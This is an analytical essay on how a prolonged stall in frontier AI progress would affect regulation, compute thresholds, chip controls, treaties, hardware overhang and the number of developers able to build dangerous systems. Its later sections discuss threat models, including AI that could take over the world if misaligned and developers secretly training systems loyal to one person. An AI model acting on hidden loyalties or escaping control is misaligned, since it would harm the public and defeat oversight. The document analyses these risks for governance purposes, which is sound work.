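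They also looked at a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far. It catches a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which a regulator could plan for. The number stays low because the largest training run keeps growing. In a stall, it would probably climb, because chips would keep getting cheaper and more developers would come within a factor of ten of the largest run. The threshold would also stop rising while the dangerous capability became possible with less compute.

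Heim and Koessler recommend using a compute threshold only as a first filter, because officials can calculate compute before training starts and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it. Officials should then use more expensive tests of what the model can do to decide which precautions to require. Heim and Koessler also argue that the threshold need not fall as fast as algorithms improve, since society may get better at coping with a given capability. During a stall, evaluators would have years to study one fixed set of dangers, and could probably tell harmless models from harmful ones better than they can now. But better tests help only with models that are tested, and a developer below the compute threshold has no duty to report its model.

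Post-training and inference make the filter less effective. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe "non-model gains", which are improvements from running a model for longer, connecting it to tools or giving it special data. In one of their examples, a technique for combining many attempts at an answer let a four-billion-parameter model match OpenAI's much larger o3-mini. Someone who finds a good way to connect a model to hacking tools can publish the method, which then spreads freely. A stall would remove closed models' lead over open-weight ones, and Goemans and colleagues write that today's approach largely depends on that lead.

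They propose adding rules for companies, AI agents and cloud providers, which could check who is renting large amounts of computing power. Rules for cloud providers would stay effective longest in a stall, because running many copies of a model takes a lot of hardware even after training becomes cheap. Those rules would do little about a group that owns a few servers and wants to run one copy.

### The arithmetic of defection

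Even a perfectly drafted rule fails if somebody breaks it. If each of *n* actors has a probability *p* of building a forbidden system, independently of the others, the probability that at least one does so is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *p* at 1%, the combined risk is 5% for five actors, 11% for twelve and 39% for fifty. For fifty actors to pose the same risk as five, each actor's probability must fall to about 0.1%, a tenth of the original figure. Adding years raises the risk in the same way as adding actors. If the 1% is a yearly probability, the risk over ten years is 39% for five actors and 99% for fifty.

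The formula assumes that the actors decide independently, but they read the same research, face the same markets and often answer to the same government. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an international crisis in which each actor has a 10% chance of defecting, and that otherwise nobody defects. Each actor's overall probability of defecting is still 1%, but the chance of at least one defection is 4% for five actors and 10% for fifty, compared with 39% for fifty independent actors. Shared causes therefore weaken the argument that more actors make a defection more likely. In the extreme case where either everybody defects or nobody does, the chance of a defection is the same for fifty actors as for one.

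Assuming independence can also make the formula too optimistic. An inspectorate with a fixed budget can watch five developers closely but fifty only occasionally, so *p* may rise with *n*. The fifty are also unlikely to be equally reliable. One government with a 30% chance of defecting adds more risk than thirty companies at 1% each, which together have a 26% chance of at least one defection. The risk from a stall therefore depends heavily on who the extra actors are, and a dozen cautious universities would be much less worrying than a single desperate state.

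### Well-meaning mistakes

An actor can defect without bad intentions. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg considered a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and in which any member can take a step that affects them all. Each member estimates the value of the step, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The step therefore happens if the most optimistic member favours it, even when the average member correctly judges it harmful. One of their examples is a group of scientists who have accidentally made an airborne version of HIV and must decide whether to publish their work.

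The chance that at least one developer wrongly concludes that restarting AI progress is a good idea rises quickly with the number of developers. Suppose restarting would be harmful, and the harm is twice the standard deviation of the error in each developer's estimate. If the errors are normally distributed and independent, a single developer has a 2.3% chance of making this mistake. The chance that at least one does is 11% with five developers and 68% with fifty.

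Bostrom and colleagues propose that each actor take the others into account. Actors could share their evidence, vote, defer to an institution, or require a higher estimated benefit before acting. In the example, fifty developers would together be as safe as one if each restarted only when the estimated benefit exceeded about 1.3 standard deviations. That is a lot to ask of a company whose investors have waited years for progress. A developer also has to know roughly how many others are in its position, which is harder during a stall.

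The calculation again assumes that errors are independent. Developers who had spent a long stall studying the same models would probably make similar mistakes, so the number of developers would matter less. But their interests differ, and a developer that stands to profit from a restart will tend to be too optimistic.

### Why large treaties unravel

Governments could try to solve the problem by treaty. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked how many countries would stay in an agreement when no world government can make them. A simple version of his model has *N* identical countries. Each unit of restraint benefits all of them equally, while a country's cost rises with the square of its own restraint. Treaty members choose the restraint that is best for the members as a group, and each outsider chooses what is best for itself.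 In a treaty with *k* members, each member therefore restrains itself *k* times as much as an outsider.

In suitable units, a member's payoff is

*k*<sup>2</sup>/2 + *N* − *k*,

and if it leaves, the remaining members cut back a little and its payoff becomes

(*k* − 1)<sup>2</sup> + *N* − *k* + 1/2.

A country does at least as well by staying in the treaty as by leaving only if (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3) is zero or less, so the treaty can hold at most three members. With four members, a country gets *N* + 4 by staying and *N* + 5.5 by leaving. The limit is three whether there are ten countries or 190. Barrett found that larger treaties can survive under other assumptions about costs and benefits, but mostly when they achieve little beyond what countries would have done anyway.

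AI may not fit this model well. Cuts in pollution add up, so a country that leaves a climate treaty still gets most of the benefit of other countries' cuts. But if one reckless AI project is enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe, a country that starts one also loses the protection that other countries' restraint gave it. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) treats such problems separately. When success depends on the least careful participant, each country has good reason to comply as long as it expects all the others to, and in principle a treaty of any size can hold.

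A government has little reason to hold back if it doubts the danger or suspects that another is cheating, and with fifty members there are more governments that might do either. Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes this worse. In a 2012 experiment by Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, groups of people could pay to avert a shared loss. Most groups succeeded when they knew exactly how much they had to contribute in total, but groups almost always failed when they knew only a range. Nobody can now name the amount of compute at which an AI system becomes catastrophic, and even if somebody could, improving algorithms would keep changing that amount.

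Some treaties have overcome these incentives by giving members benefits that outsiders lack. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted its members' trade in those chemicals with nonmembers. This made staying out expensive, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Members of an AI treaty could similarly agree to sell advanced chips only to each other.

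### Chips as a point of control

Chip making is much more concentrated than AI development and could stay that way through a stall. Three companies can make the most advanced chips, and all three depend on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. The governments of the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together have authority over most of the supply chain. An agreement among so few governments is far easier to sustain than one among all the countries that might train a model. They could allow chip sales only to buyers who accept inspections, so the number of potential developers would matter less.

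This works as long as a dangerous run needs more chips than a group can obtain unnoticed. At the start of the example above, the run takes 325,000 H100s. With servers and cooling, they would draw about 455 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces, and nobody could hide them for long. Five years later, the run takes only 1,900 H100s, which would draw under three megawatts and fit in an ordinary commercial building. South Korea rented more chips than that for three of the groups in its first national AI contest. A group could also use H100s that companies have already bought, which restrictions on future sales would not affect.

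But if algorithms improve only 1.31-fold a year, the run still takes about 84,000 H100s after five years and 22,000 after ten, so chip controls would remain useful throughout a fairly long stall. The case for relying on them therefore depends on the rate of algorithmic improvement, which is the least certain number in the argument.

Export controls use the same concentration to hold back particular countries. Early in 2025, as Caputo describes, the Biden administration divided the world into three tiers. Close allies could buy freely, most countries could import up to 50,000 advanced chips a year, or more if they met strict security conditions, and rivals such as China could in effect import none. The Trump administration withdrew the scheme that May, days before companies had to comply. A control meant to last through a stall of five or ten years would have to survive several elections in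 several countries.

Controls that cut a follower's training compute to a tenth delay it by 1.6 years at the example's rates of progress, and by 3.4 years if algorithms improve only 1.31-fold a year. These delays are worthwhile when the frontier is moving, because defenders can use the time. In a ten-year stall, the follower still reaches the old frontier long before progress resumes. The controls also give the country they target a reason to build its own chip industry, which is easier when the frontier isn't moving. They remain more effective against large-scale use, which takes many chips however cheap training becomes.

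### Does delay help the regulators?

A stall gives both governments and developers time. Governments could use it to train inspectors, agree on tests and build equipment that checks what a data centre is doing without exposing its owner's secrets. Present agreements show that this work is at an early stage. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among the matters needing immediate results, but the Canadian government's text of the same declaration omits the word.

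The history of nuclear inspection gives some idea of how long it takes to develop an effective inspection system. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War how large a secret programme Iraq had been running alongside its declared facilities. In 1997, 40 years after its founding, the agency approved a model agreement that gave inspectors much wider rights of access, but countries could still choose whether to sign. A stall of a few years might be long enough to set up an AI inspectorate but too short to learn where it fails.

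Fogelson and colleagues observe that if powerful AI becomes available to many actors, regulators will need either everyone to comply or enforcement built into the chips, and that built-in enforcement requires substantial new technology and political will. A long stall would at least allow time to replace the hardware, and better chips could shorten the process. If spending on chips stays flat and each dollar buys 49% more computing power every year, the chips that existed at the start will provide at most about 14% of the total after five years. By then, most of the world's computing power could be in chips designed for monitoring.

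The old chips are the problem, because that 14% equals all the computing power the world had when the stall began. If one training run then takes 1,900 H100s instead of 325,000, a small fraction of the unmonitored chips is enough for many runs. Some of those chips would have failed by then, and some would belong to companies willing to register them. A funding collapse would make the problem worse, since companies would buy fewer new chips and sell old ones cheaply to any buyer.

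### Aircraft and germs

States already regulate some dangerous activities with many participants. More than a thousand airlines fly under rules that 193 countries agreed through the International Civil Aviation Organization, and flying has become extremely safe. This is good evidence that having many participants doesn't by itself make regulation fail. But airliners are large, registered and visible on radar, and two manufacturers make almost all the big ones. A crash kills an airline's own passengers and drives away customers, so the airline wants most of the precautions its regulator wants. Investigators also learn from each accident, which works only if no single accident is a global catastrophe.

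Pathogens are a closer match. Thousands of laboratories work with them, the equipment is cheap and has peaceful uses, and one release can harm people everywhere. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has more than 180 parties but no inspection system. The Soviet Union helped draft it, then ran an enormous secret weapons programme for almost two decades. National licensing restricts who may hold dangerous samples, but in 2017 a Canadian team reported that it had rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by post, for around $100,000. Falling costs had opened a way around controls on physical samples, as better algorithms would for controls on chips.

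No biological attack is known to have killed people on a large scale since the Biological Weapons Convention, which is some evidence that the treaty has helped. It is hard to say how much it contributed, because biological weapons are difficult to make and aim, and few groups have wanted them. An advanced AI system also makes money for its owner, so more people will try to build one.

### A treaty that limits research

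Most proposals would periodically revise their thresholds as compute needs fall. The draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 tries to stop compute needs from falling. MIRI, a research group that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk, wants the United States and China to lead a coalition to halt progress towards it. The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and puts those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> under supervision. Owners must move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. The draft also prohibits research that would make training more efficient or help somebody evade inspection.

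These limits are far stricter than any law in force. V4 Pro took almost ten times as much compute as the ban allows. In 2023 the database that Kumar and Manning used already contained 19 models above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and 54 above 10<sup>23</sup>. Supervisors would therefore have had to oversee far more developers than the EU does.

The research ban exists because compute limits alone would not last. Sixteen H100s running for a year at 40% of their peak speed perform about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. A group with that many chips needs no registration, though an unsupervised run of that size would still break the rules. If algorithms kept improving 2.8-fold a year, those 16 chips could in theory match a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP after 8.3 years. That would take 16.5 years if the ban halved the rate of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, and would never happen if the ban stopped progress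 entirely. The 8.3-year and 16.5-year estimates extrapolate the trend well beyond anything researchers have observed, particularly for such small runs, but they show why MIRI considers limits on research necessary.

Those limits would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity, but a better training method may begin as a few lines of code or an idea in a conversation. MIRI's draft relies partly on interviews with researchers, intelligence gathering and protection for whistleblowers. These methods seem workable for the few thousand people who do advanced AI research at leading companies. If universities, start-ups and national projects all learned to build frontier models during a stall, there would be many more people to watch, in more countries, and much of their work would look like ordinary computer science. Such a ban would also restrict a lot of harmless research,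 and MIRI accepts that governments don't yet have the political will for its treaty.

The timing of a ban matters as much as its wording. A ban that began on the first day of a stall would keep the number of H100s needed for the dangerous run in the example at 325,000. If governments waited five years, the better methods would already be published, the run would need only 1,900, and no later treaty could erase that knowledge.

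## When progress resumes, who builds the dangerous system first?

A long stall could let a dozen developers reach the old frontier, but they would be equally close to building a dangerous system only if all of them could make the next advance. Whether they could depends on how the stall ends. Bigger training runs might become possible or profitable again, someone might find a new method that works on existing chips, or small improvements might gradually advance the frontier.

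### Bigger training runs

Progress could resume if investors returned, a legal limit ended, or new kinds of data made large runs worthwhile again. The next system would then be built by a developer that could pay for it, and the stall would have lowered the price. The table shows what a more powerful successor to the billion-dollar frontier model in the earlier calculations would cost after five years, using two of the earlier rates of cost decline.

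| Effective compute needed, compared with the old frontier | Cost if costs fall 3.92-fold a year | Cost if costs fall 1.95-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| The same | $1.1 million | $35 million |
| 10 times | $11 million | $350 million |
| 100 times | $110 million | $3.5 billion |
| 1,000 times | $1.1 billion | $35 billion |
| 10,000 times | $11 billion | $350 billion |

GPT-4 took about 65 times as much training compute as GPT-3. If the dangerous system needs 100 times as much as the old frontier systems, it could be within reach of all ten or so large developers and several governments, or of only the richest few. If it needs 10,000 times as much, the developers who caught up during the stall could not attempt it, and only a handful could.

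The biggest spender also has an advantage that the table leaves out, because many known methods save more compute in larger runs. When runs grow again, whoever runs the largest one gets extra savings without inventing anything. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as moderate evidence that attempts to limit algorithmic progress will fail unless something also limits compute.

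It is harder to say how abruptly the frontier would move. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple models of a pause. In one, capability follows an underlying curve, and a developer that resumes after a pause jumps back up to it. In the other, progress resumes at the old rate, so a three-year pause delays everything by three years. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between. A jump would be more dangerous, because several years of progress would arrive quickly and the developer with the most chips would jump furthest. The danger also depends on whether a legal limit ends overnight or rises in stages. Raising it in stages keeps many developers together at the limit and lets regulators test each new level.

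### Overhang

A jump requires a hardware overhang that a new method or a larger run could use at once. In the usual version of the worry, as Heninger (2023) describes it in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a worldwide ban stops AI progress for five years while chips keep improving, and developers can train with far more compute as soon as it ends. Heninger looked for similar cases in other technologies and found none.

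Estimates of the size of an overhang vary widely. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* calculated that after a three-year pause, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute. That requires compute per dollar to grow fourfold a year. At the 1.49-fold annual growth that Epoch AI measured, a billion dollars would buy 3.3 times as much.

The stock of chips can grow much faster than that if companies keep buying more. Second Thoughts reports that installed AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, which would make it 35 times larger after three years and 380 times larger after five. If spending were flat, the stock would still grow at least sevenfold in five years. After a funding collapse, it might hardly grow. An overhang is therefore largest when a rule limits training while demand for existing AI keeps chip production high.

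*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, the August 2023 essay that the commenter was answering, argues that a pause would shrink the overhang. With no large runs to prepare for, companies would buy fewer chips, spend less on research and tools, and hire fewer people. Some of that work has to happen in sequence, so developers could not catch up all at once afterwards. The essay argues that a pause would leave safety researchers less time to study powerful systems only if developers used up the overhang within months, or a year at most. The commenter replied that a realistic pause would cap only the largest runs, and that hobbyists and others would go on making smaller models cheaper. The essay is right about a stall that reduces investment across the field, and the commenter is right about one in which work on smaller models continues.

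The present AI boom began with an overhang of sorts. Second Thoughts explains that before ChatGPT, factories already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and huge amounts of text were already digital. AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, but this took four years because companies had to design better chips and build data centres for them. Those data centres would already be running when the next new method arrived.

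### Byrnes's case for a cheap new method

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that the next method may need so little hardware that the overhang already exists. Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, believes language models will never reach AGI, because nearly all their ability comes from imitating human writing.

Byrnes's evidence that something better exists is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. It consists of about 100 million similar units that contain almost no knowledge at birth and learn from experience. The instructions for building it and the rest of the body must fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes. Yet people with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple and very general learning method must exist, and that nobody has found it yet.

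Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run an AI of human ability at human speed, and even train it from scratch. He puts the training compute at less than a thousandth of what GPT-4 used, or about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility, could complete that training in about five weeks. Renting them for that long would cost about $42,000 at the price assumed earlier. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of actors worldwide to be able to train such a system once the method is known.

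He also expects only 0 to 30 person-years of work to separate the method's first impressive results from superintelligence, whereas the *AI 2027* forecasters estimated millions. A language model reaches roughly human level quickly by imitation and then finds it hard to go further. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did, so most of the difficulty would come before it did anything that language models cannot. Going from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent might take two years, or a single training run.

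If Byrnes is right, catching up with the old frontier hardly matters. The new method would not build on the old models, so a small team that never trained one could still build the dangerous system first. He thinks the method is probably 5 to 25 years away. It could arrive without any stall, but a stall could bring it closer if researchers and investors turned to other approaches. The AI researcher François Chollet has argued that the success of language models drew attention and money away from those approaches.

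### Objections to Byrnes

The hardware estimate is very uncertain. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses hold no more than about 100 billion bits of incompressible information. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming graphics card, though Byrnes lists several doubts about his figure. Allowing one byte per synapse instead gives 100 terabytes, 8,000 times as much.

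But even if his compute estimate is far too low, he could still be right that many actors could afford the method. If a brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a common middle estimate, twenty years of learning would take about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about 30 times his figure. This would cost about $1.3 million at the same rental price, and about $180,000 after five more years of hardware progress.

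Byrnes's claim about speed is more doubtful. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on Byrnes's essay that weaker versions of a method normally come first. Developers would probably combine these versions with language models and run them on the biggest clusters available, because an immature method wastes compute. Greenblatt expects somebody with a much larger cluster to have trained a system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Whoever owned the most chips would then have the advantage.

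Greenblatt adds that the core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide but still took years to develop. He also thinks AlphaZero is a weaker example than it seems. By his estimate, going from a skilled human level at Go to far beyond the best players takes 30 to 300 times more compute, and earlier programs spent years within the human range.

Another commenter argued that evolution keeps a change only if it helps at the time, so the brain's method must have developed through steps that were each useful. Researchers who rediscovered some of those steps should therefore get a partly capable AI first. Someone replied that engineers copying a finished steam engine part by part may have nothing that works until they add the last part. Byrnes accepts that brain-like AI will work badly before it works well, but expects the bad versions to go unnoticed because language models will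 already do better.

Events since 2025 count against part of his case. He expected language models to remain everyday research aids, like search engines, but METR tentatively attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to help from AI. The leaders' systems may therefore help find the next learning method, in which case the leaders would know about it first. The cortex shows that a more efficient method is possible, but it is little guide to how soon anyone will find one or whether a small team could do it.

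### Companies looking for a new method

Investors are already funding the search for new AI methods. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a growing group of "neolabs", start-ups that do research before they build products. The best known is AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded after about 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun considers language models a dead end. AMI is building "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings will change.

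The AMI figure in the table comes from Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation* (Dotson, 2026) covers another company building world models, and *France's Arlequin AI raises €28m to build alternative AI architecture* (Butcher, 2026) covers a smaller French company with a different approach.

| Company | Aim | Funding |
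|---|---|---|
| Flapping Airplanes | Training with far less data and compute | $180 million in January 2026, $1 billion in October |
| AMI Labs | World models | $1.03 billion |
| Odyssey | World models | $310 million |
| Mirendil | AI research | $200 million |
| Arlequin AI | Finding relationships in very large datasets | €28 million |
| Flourish | Brain-inspired AI that uses less energy | Reportedly seeking about $500 million in May 2026 |

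Excluding Flourish, these companies have raised about $2.75 billion, roughly what Alphabet pays SpaceX for three months of chip rental. That is very little if a new method needs enormous clusters, but plenty if Byrnes is right that it doesn't.

Even if one of these companies succeeded, it might not keep its method to itself. Flapping Airplanes plans to sell its technology to other AI companies, and its investors include Nvidia and Alphabet's venture fund. According to Second Thoughts, OpenAI and Anthropic are at least as likely to absorb a start-up's new idea as to lose to it. Some of the neolabs' goals are also modest. Asher Spector, a co-founder of Flapping Airplanes, said getting 10% more performance from each chip would be "tremendously economically valuable". A gain of that size wouldn't restart a stalled frontier on its own.

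### Small gains

Progress might resume through many efficiency improvements together. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the inventions they tested saved less than half the compute, so most would not put a developer far ahead on their own. If a developer secretly doubled its training efficiency, rivals with the same budget would catch up in about six months if their own efficiency improved 3.92-fold a year, or in about a year if it improved 1.95-fold.

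The advantage could disappear even faster. MIRI's central estimate is that the compute needed for an existing capability falls about 20-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold. At 20-fold a year, a twofold advantage lasts less than three months.

This ending is closest to what the argument about stalls describes. Developers who were evenly matched stay roughly even, and several could reach a dangerous capability within months of each other. It also gives the most warning, because each system is only a little more capable than one that people have already tested. But governments would have no single event from which to learn that the stall was over, and developers might pass the threshold for dangerous capability before anyone agreed where it was.

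### The case for arriving early

OpenAI's 2023 preference for reaching AGI soon, through a gradual takeoff, was partly an attempt to avoid an overhang. Outsiders who did not fully agree with the reasoning later reconstructed it. In their account of it, a later start would be better, all else equal, but a gradual takeoff was more likely if it began early, while there were few idle chips and only a handful of frontier developers, all of them Western and most of them openly worried about the risks.

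Another premise of the argument is that a year during takeoff is more valuable than a year before it, because safety researchers learn most from systems that resemble the dangerous ones and governments tend to regulate only what already exists. A gradual takeoff also gives more actors time to catch up. In the reconstruction, this is a disadvantage that an early start would limit.

Some of these conditions no longer hold. Four of the ten or so large developers are Chinese, and the best Chinese models are rarely more than a year behind.

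Critics also object that racing does not use up the overhang. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that Altman later built much more computing hardware. The thousandfold growth in capacity since 2022 supports the objection. A new method discovered today would have far more chips to run on than one discovered in 2023. Chips already in use provide less protection than the argument for racing assumes, since their owners would switch them to a more valuable use.

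The supplement gives two further reasons to doubt that full use of hardware keeps progress gradual. Training a model takes far more chips than running one copy, so once training ends, the same chips can run a great many copies. And an AI that at first needs much of the world's computing power might soon find better algorithms and chip designs that would let thousands of copies run on the same hardware. A race would not prevent either of these, though both could also happen after a stall.

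### Different leaders in 2035

A long delay could also change who leads. The philosopher Toby Ord considers this in *Broad Timelines*, which the research group Forethought published in 2026. Ord forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80% interval is 3 to 100 years. He gives it about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years.

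If the dangerous system comes in 2035, Ord thinks today's leading companies may no longer lead. A bubble may have burst and ruined the companies that had borrowed or spent too much. China may be ahead on chips, because 13 years of export controls will have given it reason to build its own industry, or it may have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its main chip supplier. The core technology may also be different, since the Transformer is only about nine years old. People who warn about AI risk may have lost influence after years in which the worst did not happen.

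Ord's scenarios are only possibilities, and a stall is only one possible cause of the late arrival he is writing about. The scenarios are also more about which actors lead than how many. A burst bubble could replace five American companies with two Chinese ones, which would make the field smaller. Still, the scenarios weaken the case for any plan that relies on today's leaders staying cautious, such as the voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Ord advises people to be less enthusiastic about approaches that depend on the details of today's world.

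### How much time a lead would buy

The first developer to pass the old frontier would have some time before others followed. The table's estimates of this lead are based on the calculations above, the lags that outside groups have measured, and two cases in which developers copied a method. R1 followed o1-preview after four months, and the rebuilt AlphaFold 2 followed the original after seven.

| How progress resumes | What followers lack | Likely lead |
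|---|---|---|
| Bigger training runs | Money and chips | 3 to 8 months over close rivals, 1.7 years over one with a tenth of the budget |
| New method that outsiders know about | Details of how it works | 4 to 7 months |
| New method that stays secret | Knowledge that it exists | Until a leak or a second discovery |
| Small gains | One or two improvements | 3 to 12 months |

Copying could be quicker after a stall because the hardware would already be in place and many more groups would know how to train large models. In early 2025, DeepScaleR, a model with fewer than two billion parameters, became competitive with frontier models on school mathematics after about $4,500 of extra training. It was poor at almost everything else, and it started from a small model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

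Whether one developer or many get close to a dangerous system depends mainly on how the leader's head start compares with the time it takes to get from a method's first success to that system. If followers are four months behind and the dangerous system is two years of work away, they will copy the method long before anyone finishes, and many developers will get close at about the same time. If it is two weeks away, the first developer will get there alone. Byrnes thinks a system like that could overpower everyone else, so it would make little difference whether ten developers or a thousand were close behind. The number of developers would still matter before the first success, because with more of them searching, the first to succeed might be one of the least careful.

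A first mover with a four-month lead could, if it wanted to, accept a six-week delay like Anthropic's, or the 60-day wait that Amodei has proposed, and still be ahead. But LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*), and a founder with that view has little reason to give up part of a lead to test for that risk.

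Using the lead well also tends to shorten it, because outside testers and other governments can only help if they know about the system, and each person who learns how it works may pass the method on. Byrnes thinks that even a group with excellent secrecy and a long lead could slow the last stage by months at best.

Four months is very little time to reach an international agreement unless governments have already prepared one. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty in under two weeks in July 1963, but they had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958. Governments could use a stall to prepare an AI agreement in the same way. But they would have to write rules for a system that nobody had built yet, and some of the developers they needed to persuade might not exist when the talks began.

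## Could a crowded field be safer than a concentrated race?

A crowded field makes it harder for one company or government to seize power with AI, and it gives more people the means to catch and correct a dangerous system. But it also puts dangerous systems within reach of more people who might misuse them. Which effect matters more depends on whether a disaster requires one actor to be far ahead of everyone else, or only a malicious or careless actor with the same AI as everybody else.

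### Seizing power

A coup usually needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep the government running, and either group can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of both groups. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey nobody else. A developer could secretly train widely used systems to serve one person. Or a small group could keep the best systems for itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons better than any opponent could. That last route is much harder if a dozen developers have equally good systems.

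Davidson and Hadshar consider a related choice in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note. They argue that merging all Western development into one project would remove the rivals who have the skill and motive to expose misconduct, including secret loyalties. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone outside it would have weaker AI. Its designers could add safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt and resell its models, but the project could drop them once it was powerful enough, while a company with competitors has to keep selling to survive. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that centralisation is probably harmful overall, but are very uncertain. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and someone who puts it much higher might reach the opposite conclusion.

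They compare one project with several, which doesn't show that twelve developers are safer than four. Suppose each rival independently has a 50% chance of noticing a plot. With two developers, the only rival notices half the time. With four, the chance that at least one rival notices is 88%, and with twelve it is almost 100%. The first few rivals add most of the protection, and also most of the danger in the race models. The risk of a coup is therefore a strong reason to avoid a monopoly, but only a weak reason to prefer many developers to a few.

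Actors with equally good models would not be equally powerful, because one with most of the world's chips could run far more copies and overwhelm the others. Spreading AI among countries also does little to protect people from their own rulers. A ruler who wants to stay in power needs better AI than the opposition at home, but doesn't need better AI than foreign companies. If a stall let twenty governments each build a frontier model in a single national project, more rulers would have the means to govern without the consent of their soldiers and officials.

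*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) opposes a monopoly for a different reason. Satellites could easily spot a huge American project to build superintelligence, and China would probably sabotage it rather than wait to be dominated. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage already restrains the great powers, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. But states can only sabotage projects they can find, and a dangerous training run would become easier to hide as better methods reduced the number of chips it needed. A long stall could therefore weaken this deterrent while the number of possible projects grew.

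### Familiar AI and many defenders

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for dispersal in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. If most software relies on the same few models, an attacker who finds a flaw in one can exploit it everywhere, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that depends on keeping models secret is also badly prepared when one leaks. Under nonproliferation, only researchers inside a few companies get the deep access that safety work requires.

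Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where attacks arrive. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email filter can detect a suspicious pattern, and a browser can block a fake website. These defences work whichever model the attacker used, so the number of models matters less.

They also expect people to learn from experience, because organisations usually trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well on minor ones. Of the four self-driving car companies they discuss, Waymo was the most cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They say social media went differently, partly because it is hard to prove that a particular product caused a particular harm.

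A long stall would help this kind of learning by giving engineers, courts and insurers years to get used to one generation of AI. At present, a new model arrives before anyone fully understands the last. But if hundreds of companies ran modified copies of the same open-weight model, it might be hard to tell whose changes had caused an accident, and the market would then punish carelessness less reliably than it did with cars. The first system to pass the old frontier could also behave in ways nobody had seen, since all this experience would be with older systems.

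Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. They also concede that some of the policies they favour, including the release of open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course. That is reasonable for most of the policies, but not for releasing open models, because nobody can recall the weights once they are on the internet.

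### One person is enough

Bostrom gives the most general argument against dispersal in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His example is a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to do this, that would be about 8,000 people today, and cities could not survive.

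Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point make such devastation extremely likely unless governments become much better at stopping individuals and cooperating with each other. He does not claim to know that the urn contains a black ball. If it does, though, prevention might require constant surveillance of everyone, which he acknowledges a tyrant could misuse. Surveillance could thus bring about the seizure of power that dispersing AI capability is meant to prevent.

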